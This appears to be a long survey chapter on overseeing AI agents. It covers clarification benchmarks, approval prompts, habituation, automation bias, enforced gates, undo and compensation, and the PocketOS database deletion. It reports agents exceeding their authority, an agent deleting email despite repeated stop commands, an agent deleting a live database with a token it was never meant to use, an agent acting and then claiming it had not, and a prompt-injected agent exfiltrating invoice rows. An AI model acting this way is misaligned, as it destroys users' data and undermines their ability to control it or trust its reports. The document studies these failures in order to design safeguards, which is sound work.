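A fair test of caution has to include requests that need no question, because otherwise an agent could pass by always asking. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The two tasks in a pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong for the agent to act. In one pair, the user wants a briefing based on an approved 2024 policy document. The agent should hold back in the version where the file is marked 2024 but the official registry lists 2025. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as holding back.

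An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts in one version and holds back in the other, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and the average was 45.7%. The models were right on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act but only 59.1% of those where they should hold back.

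The cause of the doubt made a large difference to the paired score. Averaged over the 17 models, the score was about 51% when a required detail was missing, 39% when the requested action was ambiguous and 28% when the evidence conflicted. In tasks where the warning sign appeared only during the work, 74% of the failures to hold back came after the agent had seen the sign in a tool's output, so more searching would not have prevented those failures.

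Seven models pointed out that the user's conditions for rebooking contradicted each other, but only after cancelling a flight. In 2.6% of the runs where the agent was supposed to hold back, it acted and then told the user it had not, leaving the user no reason to check.

Two models with nearly the same paired score can suit quite different jobs. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted correctly on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and held back on 65.4% of those that didn't. Claude Opus 4.7, with a paired score of 59.4%, acted correctly on 76.5% of the first group and held back on 79.0% of the second. All the models in the test date from May 2026 or earlier. The newer models' perfect record with a visible second reservation suggests that this weakness is shrinking, but that result covers only one kind of ambiguity.

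Neither number measures how many of an agent's questions were unnecessary. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, measured this by using two standard tests and making half the tasks vague. In the online shopping test, he removed details such as colour from the request. In the simulated household test, "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". He counted a question as unnecessary if it was about a task he had not made vague.

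In Matsnev's method, the model separately rates its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request at each step. The doubt rating runs from 0 for a complete request to 1 when critical details are missing, and the agent must ask the user for clarification whenever it is 0.5 or higher. With a single confidence score, a low value could mean either that the request is vague or that the task is hard, and the agent should ask only if the request is vague.

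Averaged over five models, the change had these effects:

| Test and method | Vague requests on which the agent asked | Questions that were needless |
|---|---|---|
| Shop, one number | 14% | 74% |
| Shop, two numbers | 48% | 55% |
| Household, one number | 34% | 28% |
| Household, two numbers | 70% | 29% |

In the household, the agents noticed twice as many vague requests, and the share of needless questions barely rose. The shop results are poor under either method. Since half the requests were vague, an agent asking at random would waste only 50% of its questions. One possible reason for the poor shop results is that even a complete shopping request leaves some choices open, so a few of the "needless" questions may have been sensible.

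With two numbers, the share of questions that were needless ranged across models from 31% to 76% in the shop and from 6% to 44% in the household. Raising the household cutoff to 0.75 cut DeepSeek-V3.2's share from 41% to 20%, but GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions. A designer therefore has to tune the cutoff for each model. The extra self-assessment also slightly lowered average task success over all the tests, from 28.6% to 27.0%.

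Telling a model to be careful can make it stop needlessly far more often. In tests by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, GPT-4o went ahead with 19 of 24 actions that the user had explicitly authorised. With a safety instruction in its prompt, it went ahead with only one, and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped from seven to two. With the software checks described earlier instead of the instruction, GPT-4o completed 22 and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 19. Gemini 2.5 Pro became both safer and more usable with the instruction alone, so an organisation can't predict the effect without measuring it.

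### Does asking defeat the purpose of delegating?

People delegate tasks to save attention, and an agent that keeps asking questions takes up that attention again. In an extreme example, Zhao and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, working in their shop, not to accept a name and zip code as proof of identity if the search tool warned that other customers might match. The models then waited for an email address that the customers didn't have. On tasks with only one customer of that name, the number they completed fell from 67 of 80 to 2.

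The best reply is that poor lookups cause most of these questions. Suppose an airline's agent receives 10,000 cancellation requests, and in ten of them two reservations match the name. If the search shows only the first match, an agent that never asks will cancel the wrong reservation about five times. The agent can't tell which requests have two matches, so it would have to ask all 10,000 users to prevent those five errors. If the search also returns the number of matches, the agent needs to ask only ten.

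This also narrows the disagreement between the look-or-ask standard and the cost rule given earlier, p × k × L > c. The standard requires a question whenever the doubt is open, however unlikely a second match is, while the cost rule would often let the agent proceed without asking. With the first-match search, the chance of a wrong cancellation is 0.05%. At 60p a question, and assuming the answer always settles the matter, asking pays only if a wrong cancellation costs more than £1,200. With a count, the chance is 50% in the ten doubtful cases and zero in the rest, so asking pays in those ten if a mistake costs more than £1.20. For a flight, the standard and the cost rule then lead to the same decision.

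If a lookup leaves some doubt about what the user meant, the agent can still choose a useful question. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes asking only when the answer should reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and improve how the agent uses its tools. Information gain is the entropy, or uncertainty, before the question minus the expected entropy after the answer. If the user is equally likely to mean either of two reservations, the entropy is 1 bit. Asking for the travel date removes the whole bit if the dates differ, while asking the user to confirm the name "Sophia Silva" removes none of it if both reservations are under that name.

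An agent can also do other work while it waits for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) sets up purchasing tasks in which the buyer hasn't stated a delivery deadline. The agent can extract each supplier's current quote and calculate the full cost without knowing the deadline, so only the final choice has to wait. When several agents need the same person, a policy also determines which agent's question that person answers.

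A well-chosen question can still get an incomplete answer. Koutsopoulos and colleagues recorded 79 sessions with 19 people and found that, after the agent proposed an incorrect plan, 43% of the human replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user left it out only 7% of the time. In Matsnev's tests, asking about a vague request always reveals the full goal. Agents will probably learn less from asking real users than such tests suggest, which strengthens the case for looking first.

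## Asking a person to approve an action, and why approval misses errors

An agent that knows what the user wants may still choose a harmful way of doing it. Many systems therefore use an **approval prompt**, a request that a person allow a specific action before the system takes it. This is a kind of explicit confirmation, but it is harder to answer than a voice system's "Did you say Boston?", because the caller already knows the answer, while a person approving a command has to work out what it will do.

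### From trigger to answer

Fixed rules usually determine whether the software asks a person for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common order in which the software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The lists depend on how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

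Approval prompts differ in how much they show. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that some show only "Allow this action?", while most of those in commercial use show the raw command on a single line. Others show the lines an edit would change in a file, or a whole plan to approve before work starts.

The person who set the task usually answers the approval request. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to prompt the user often or to let another model review actions, with little for the user to see or control. After approval, the software should run exactly the action shown on the screen, and ask again if any detail has changed since.

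After a refusal, the agent may try to do the same thing another way. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent continued with a different approach, and the practitioner couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one way to handle this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) answers in place of the user. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

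If nobody answers, the fail-safe choice is to treat silence as a refusal. When Claude Code runs in auto mode with no user present, it shuts down when it reaches the limit on blocked actions. For actions that the user can reverse, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it. This saves time, but as with any implicit confirmation, the user may not be looking.

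### What the prompt shows

An approval prompt can describe the next action accurately and still leave out what makes it dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

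Hossain and colleagues tested four prompt designs on 80 volunteers, 20 for each design. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
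| The same facts, with the consequence stated in words | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last design stated the consequence directly above the buttons (the attachment "was built from raw invoice rows") but added no facts to the log. Stating the consequence seems to have helped, though the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the last design did 7.9 percentage points better than the log, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each design.

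The volunteers also saw only correct statements of the consequences. In practice, software has to work out the consequences, and the monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on it would see nothing wrong with the other 13.

A preview of the changed lines works well for edits to a document, because it shows exactly what will change. Commands are harder to preview. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the script.

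### Retyping the name, or asking a second person

Some systems make users type the name of whatever they are about to delete. Like a read-back, this forces the user to look at the target, unless they copy the name from the prompt without reading it. It should help when the agent has picked the customer database instead of the test one. It wouldn't have helped with report.csv, where the name was right but the contents were wrong.

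A second approver helps only if the two people miss different things. Hossain and colleagues didn't test pairs, but their figures for the short description allow a rough estimate. If two reviewers made independent errors and both had to approve, they would let through about 30% of unsafe requests (0.55 × 0.55) and approve only 84% of safe ones. If both missed the same unsafe requests, they would still let through 55%. The second case may be more realistic, since both would see the same uninformative prompt.

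Even if their errors were independent, the pair would do slightly worse than one person who saw the consequence described in words. Both approaches would take about the same total time, 16 seconds for each of two people or 33 seconds for one, so it makes sense to improve the prompt before adding an approver. A second approver is more useful if they have different information. A database administrator, for example, may know which systems depend on a table.

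### Habituation

People pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, which psychologists call **habituation**. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and answered permission prompts. At some point in each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

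Anthropic sells the classifier it was comparing with these testers, and the testers had none of their own files at risk, so careful developers on real projects may well do better. Low stakes don't easily explain the decline, because they were just as low at the start. But habituation may not explain all of it, because testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts.

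The volunteers in the invoice study did much better, refusing 45% of unsafe requests even with the most basic prompt. One likely reason is that half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to normal use.

When people catch fewer errors, a prompt is worth showing only if an error is more likely. In the earlier example of the online shop, where customers caught 75% of wrong parts, asking was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above 2%. If customers caught only 5%, asking would be worthwhile only above 30%. Prompts that each seem justified alone can together lower the catch rate until none of them is worth showing.

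Many users respond by turning the prompts off. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some time bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those reports, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for users to judge the action.

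### What a high approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. Anthropic infers from the 97% that many users are clicking by reflex. The experiment supports that view, but the approval rate doesn't establish it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 were dangerous.

The share of requests that a reviewer approves is

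1 − p × s − (1 − p) × f

where p is the share of requests that are dangerous, s is the share of those that the reviewer refuses, and f is the share of safe requests that the reviewer refuses. A rate of 97% fits a perfect reviewer who faces 3% dangerous requests. It also fits a poor one who faces 1%, catches 13.6% of them and refuses 2.9% of the safe requests for other reasons.

An early version of Anthropic's classifier blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff, so it probably approved actions at a higher rate than human users did. Yet a later version blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers.

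Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be reading plans more carefully. They may also have more reason to reject them, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user had in mind. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval can reflect pressure to deliver work, in which case more time would help more than better warnings.

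To measure how well reviewers catch errors, an organisation has to know which requests were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment recorded this, so its results also show how much human review would add to the classifier. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six of those 116. The testers caught 13.6% of all the dangerous commands but only about 5% of the ones the classifier missed. Adding their review to the classifier would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

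The early version of the classifier missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user intended. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

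### Automation bias

An alert, well-informed reviewer may still trust the machine too much. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

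Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

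Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 percentage points after adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only those three, the loss on them was about twice as large. Using the recommendations was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

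Diagnosing a patient is harder than approving a payment, but in both cases the person sees a plausible suggestion before forming their own view. Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, in which 72 doctors received recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which were again faulty. One group also saw the model's average accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial didn't test the traffic light and the accuracy figure separately, and the light may be green when all three models share the error.

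### Rules that users write in advance

Users could avoid many prompts by deciding in advance what an agent may do. Yan tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. A second group answered only the prompts that a model passed on. The third group began by writing a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data.

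| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted | Unrequested actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40.3% | 59.6% |
| A model passed on some actions | 10.0 | 46.1% | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 66.8% | 39.6% |

The people who wrote rules got the least protection, largely because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved most of the resulting requests. They felt no less in control than the others. Yan's study can't show why they approved more, and they saw prompts only for actions that their own rules had sent back to them.

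Some of these approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. But participants also approved 24 of 56 actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. A "never" rule would have blocked those 24 actions. For private data, such a rule would have blocked every unrequested action in the study and no necessary ones, but only 10 of 35 people chose it.

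### Written instructions and enforced rules

A rule that software enforces works differently from a rule written in the agent's instructions, which the agent can lose. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails she should archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier parts of a conversation to make room for new text. Compaction removed her instruction, and the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

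Yue wrote to the agent from her phone at 6:00 p.m. to ask what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but the deletions continued. She ran to the computer running the agent and ended all its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*. The agent then admitted that it had broken her rule and promised not to do it again. Compaction could have removed that promise too, because it was also just text in a conversation.

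Yue had asked for an approval step, but nothing outside the model required one. The step could have been enforced by giving the agent a mail account that could read but not delete messages, or by having a separate program hold each deletion until she approved it. Neither safeguard depends on the model's memory. Twelve of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed use this kind of enforcement, in which ordinary code or the user decides whether an action may proceed.

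An agent may also break a rule that it has recently read. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that arrange medical care for simulated patients and gave them a guide on when to get consent. The agents broke a permission rule in 29% of runs when they had read the guide and 39% when they had not. The guide may have helped a little, although the agents that chose to read it may have been more careful anyway.

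### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep when no software stops them. Its 286 tasks, built from 44 documented incidents, each include an action that the user's request didn't cover. In one task, the user asks for help with a programming error and suggests consulting a forum. The agent may read the forum but has no permission to post there from the user's account.

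They ran each task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools), for 6,864 runs in total. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The overall rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%), so protecting against attackers would leave much of the problem unsolved.

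These tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already overstepped, so 19.2% isn't the rate for everyday work. Some of the actions did no direct harm, but Zhang and colleagues count them because a person who delegates a task expects to set its limits and may have to answer for what the agent does.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is a correlation. The simulated user also refused every proposal that went beyond the request, whereas Yan's participants approved at least 40% of such actions, so consulting real people would probably prevent fewer of them.

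### A gate before irreversible changes

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested an enforced check and a written rule on the same problem. In each of its 365 tasks, an agent has correct work, which a message or document then wrongly blames for a fault. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate would disable the site's secure connection, but removed it anyway. The agent could not access the facts that would settle each accusation, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

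The researchers tried three safeguards with two models, each in four harnesses.

| Safeguard | Runs in which the agent damaged correct work |
|---|---|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| A gate that held back irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, switched on only when the agent seemed to be giving in to the accusation or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

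The gate on all irreversible actions reduced damaging runs by about 72%, and the written rule reduced them by about 69%, so this experiment gives little support to the idea that enforcement always beats instruction. A precise rule can work very well while it remains in the model's context. Yue's instruction was also precise, but it failed when it dropped out of the context, which would not disable a gate in separate software.

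All the accusations in the test were false, so a gate that blocked every change would have scored perfectly. The results don't measure how often these safeguards would delay a necessary repair.

### Designs that the evidence favours

Prompts should be few, because people have limited time for them. The best prompt in the invoice study took a median of 33 seconds, and at that rate 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours. Software can allow harmless actions and block forbidden ones, leaving people to judge the rest. For example, Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to do that has to leave the mode or run the command personally.

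Showing people fewer prompts isn't enough to make them careful. In Yan's study, the group with 10 prompts refused no more unrequested actions than the group with 18. Fewer prompts may help only over longer sessions, and the benefit also depends on the content of each prompt. A good prompt quotes the user's original restriction, names the exact target and describes what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends also stating whether the user could recover from the action.

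Software outside the model should carry out the person's decision. When Hossain and colleagues used their monitor to block actions as well as to inform reviewers, the share of runs in which one agent completed an unsafe action fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the blocking interfered slightly with legitimate work. The stop button should also run outside the model, so that a user can halt the agent from a phone without relying on the agent to obey a message.

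An organisation can test its approval prompts by occasionally planting fake dangerous requests that do nothing if approved, and counting how many reviewers refuse them. It should plant some late in long sessions, when reviewers are likely to miss them most often.

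## Undoing a wrong action

Approval prompts let many wrong actions through, so organisations also need ways to reverse what an agent has done. People only need to use an undo button when they notice a mistake, so it doesn't interrupt them when things go well. But some actions can't be reversed, and others seem reversible until someone tries to undo them. Researchers have paid little attention to this problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

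### What exact restoration requires

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were:

- A complete record of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action.
- Whoever is undoing the action already has the authority to write that state back, without anyone else's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

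An agent that saves a copy of a private draft before editing it can fully undo the edit. If the agent publishes the edited draft for an hour, it can restore the old page from the saved copy, but people who read the edited version still know what it said. A log of who had access to a folder last week isn't enough for the agent to restore that access if only an administrator can grant it.

The information needed to reverse an action must be saved before the agent acts. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for coordinating several agents, therefore builds each tool in three parts. The first saves this information, the second performs the action, and the third can restore the earlier state. Before a command that deletes a database, for example, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, because they could not be reconstructed afterwards.

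An undo command may also reverse less than its name implies. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo by its consequences, because restoring a file on a programmer's computer does not withdraw a software release that already contains the changed version.

### Compensation

**Compensation** is a new action that offsets a mistake without restoring the earlier state. A refund returns the money, but the customer has gone without it for some days. A correction notice reaches only some of the people who read the original message.

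*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces compensation to "sagas", a method from database research that splits a long transaction into small steps and pairs each step with an operation that offsets it. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but then can't find a hire car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. It needs both booking numbers to do this, so the software has to save them as it makes the bookings.

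Compensation can go wrong too, because it is a separate operation with its own permissions and failures, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. A hotel may charge a cancellation fee, or a refund may need a manager's approval. The agent also has to find out whether the original action happened, because refunding a payment that never arrived would be a second mistake. If the connection drops during a payment, the agent gets an error even though the payment may have gone through.

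*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that any rule permitting an action with side effects should also name its compensation, meaning a step that reverses or offsets those effects. Whoever writes the rule then has to find out in advance whether such a step exists. The paper also warns that compensation becomes harder when several agents work at once. For example, one agent may cancel a hotel room just after another has sent a parcel there.

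### Delayed execution as a chance to cancel

With **delayed execution**, the software accepts an action but waits before carrying it out. Email programs that offer to "unsend" a message often do this by holding the message for a few seconds before sending it. Cancelling during the wait is as good as exact restoration because nothing has reached anyone outside the system.

*Cordon* (2026) extends the idea to an agent's whole task. The agent makes its changes in a local state that the software can reverse, while the software holds back messages and other outside effects. The software then checks the complete sequence before releasing anything. Such a check might catch the problem with the invoice file described earlier, where each step looked ordinary but the steps together broke the user's restriction.

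However, the wait also delays correct actions. A 48-hour wait is acceptable before deleting a database, but not before sending a customer a login code.

### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone could undo them. The examples below come from their tests of Git, a program that records versions of code, and SQLite, a small database.

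| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Viewing the code changes selected for the next saved version | Act |
| R1, restorable | Saving a new version on the same computer | Act, then notify the user |
| R2, compensable | Creating a database table, which a later command can delete | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Clearing the selection of changes, which may have included only part of a file | Ask every time |
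| R4, irreversible | Overwriting database records without saving the old values | Never act without explicit authorisation |

If an action has several effects, the least reversible one determines its class. The software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as R4, which is the fail-safe choice. Sending content to outsiders is always R4, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on details that its name doesn't reveal. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened browser tabs containing unsaved text. Text in a plain box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich editor, which allows formatting, was lost in all three.

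#### The registry and its reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help classify 536 tools that agents reach through 20 servers. They put 333 in R0, the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they called 115 irreversible and only 31 restorable.

Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. The ratings matched the registry for 75, or 50.7%. Another 67 were higher, meaning less reversible, and six were lower. Sufi is a coauthor and approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for 139 of the 148, so the agreement doesn't measure accuracy. The sample included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes, where the ratings rarely matched. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the agreement to about 74%, mainly because most tools only read information.

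The breakdown by class is more worrying than the total. Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, Sufi rated only one as restorable, 15 as compensable, ten as hard to recover and five as irreversible. An agent can make restorable (R1) changes without asking, so a wrong label does the most damage in this class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change or who could reverse it. An organisation that adopts the classes would have to settle those questions for its own systems.

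#### The replay over recorded runs

To estimate how often such a scheme would interrupt people, Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and counted the approval requests it would have produced. In the 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule requiring approval before every action that changes something.

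The classes let agents make reversible changes freely, but this didn't reduce the number of prompts, because few actions in these runs were restorable. Saving copies before private file edits would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests. Under either rule, about 85% of the harmless runs that had originally succeeded would have included at least one prompt.

The replay also included 949 runs with planted malicious instructions. In 29 of them, the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. The class-based scheme would have prompted a question about that action in all 29 runs, and the simple rule in 18. The difference depends entirely on the assumption that an agent can leak data by requesting a web page. When the researchers treated web page requests as ordinary reading, the class-based scheme's count also fell to 18.

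Nobody answered any of these requests, so no agent had to respond to a refusal. The replay therefore can't show whether the scheme prevents harm, whether people would approve the right actions, or how many tasks agents would still finish. All the runs came from one early-2025 model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the researchers classified the benchmarks' tools using their own judgment.

### When restoring a file erases a colleague's work

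Restoring a saved copy can cause a new loss if somebody has changed the file since the agent did. For example, if an agent wrongly edits the delivery time in a shop's terms and a colleague later updates the returns period, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit would also erase the colleague's update.

| Version of the file | Delivery | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Copy saved before the agent's edit | 5 days | 30 days |
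| After the agent's edit | 3 days | 30 days |
| After the colleague's edit | 3 days | 60 days |
| After restoring the saved copy | 5 days | 30 days |
| After a three-way merge | 5 days | 60 days |

Restoring the whole file corrects the delivery time but erases the colleague's change. Conflict detection can prevent this. Before restoring the file, the software compares the current version with the one the agent left. If they differ, someone has edited the file since, so the software stops and asks a person.

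A three-way merge finds what the colleague changed by comparing the agent's version with the current one, then applies that change to the saved copy. If the colleague had instead changed the delivery time to 4 days, both edits would affect the same line. The software couldn't determine which time was right, so a person would have to decide.

Waghmare and Sufi tested these methods on four variants of a small text file. Restoring the whole file erased the later edit every time. The merge preserved it whenever the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a person to resolve the conflict whenever they were on the same line. The later edits all came before the restoration began, so the tests don't show what happens when someone edits the file during the restoration.

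The same problem arises in databases. In another test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the researchers undid the agent's action by deleting the table. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, but the other person's row was gone. An organisation that checks only whether the old state has returned would count this undo as a success.

To undo an agent's change to a single record, the software can check whether the record still holds the value the agent wrote, and restore the old value only if it does. In the tests, this reversed the change when nobody else had edited the record and did nothing otherwise.

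### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations and payments. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion of its live database to 24 April 2026, a Friday. The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote it the next day, before anyone had recovered the data. Railway, the company that hosted the database, gave its side in a post by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Together they give this sequence:

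1. Cursor, a programming agent running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment. It ran into login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
2. The agent looked for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account.
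3. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request. The volume held the live database, and Railway's system deleted it at once, without asking anyone to confirm.
4. The volume's backups disappeared with it. The newest backup that PocketOS could still restore was three months old.
5. Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

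On Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup and helped its customers reconstruct the missing three months of data from payment records, calendars and emails. On Monday 27 April, Railway's chief executive told Crane that the company had recovered the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Crane's post spread before the recovery, so many readers may remember the loss as permanent.

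Crane wrote that the backups were missing because Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, while Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion spread to the backups and made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, but Abdelwahab doesn't say whether the recovery came from those.

Several safeguards could have interrupted the sequence:

| What went wrong | What would probably have stopped it |
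|---|---|
| The agent chose deletion as a repair | Looking up what used the volume, or a gate that blocks deletions nobody requested |
| A token for web domains could delete a database | A token limited to changing domains |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay, or confirmation by a person through another channel |
| The backups disappeared too | A recent copy stored outside the volume and the account |
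| Nobody knew whether recovery was possible | A recovery procedure that staff had already practised |

Crane complained that Railway's tokens had no limits. Abdelwahab replied that narrower ones existed but that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. The narrowest tokens he describes restrict access to one project and one environment. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even one of these might have let the agent delete the live database, so only a limit on the type of action would clearly have helped.

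Asking for the volume's name wouldn't have been enough either, because an agent can type it. Crane suggests confirmation by text message or email, which works if the agent can't read the replies.

The agent already had written rules. When Crane asked for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands. That rule was about Git commands, so it didn't plainly cover a deletion at Railway. The explanation is also weak evidence of what caused the mistake, since a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

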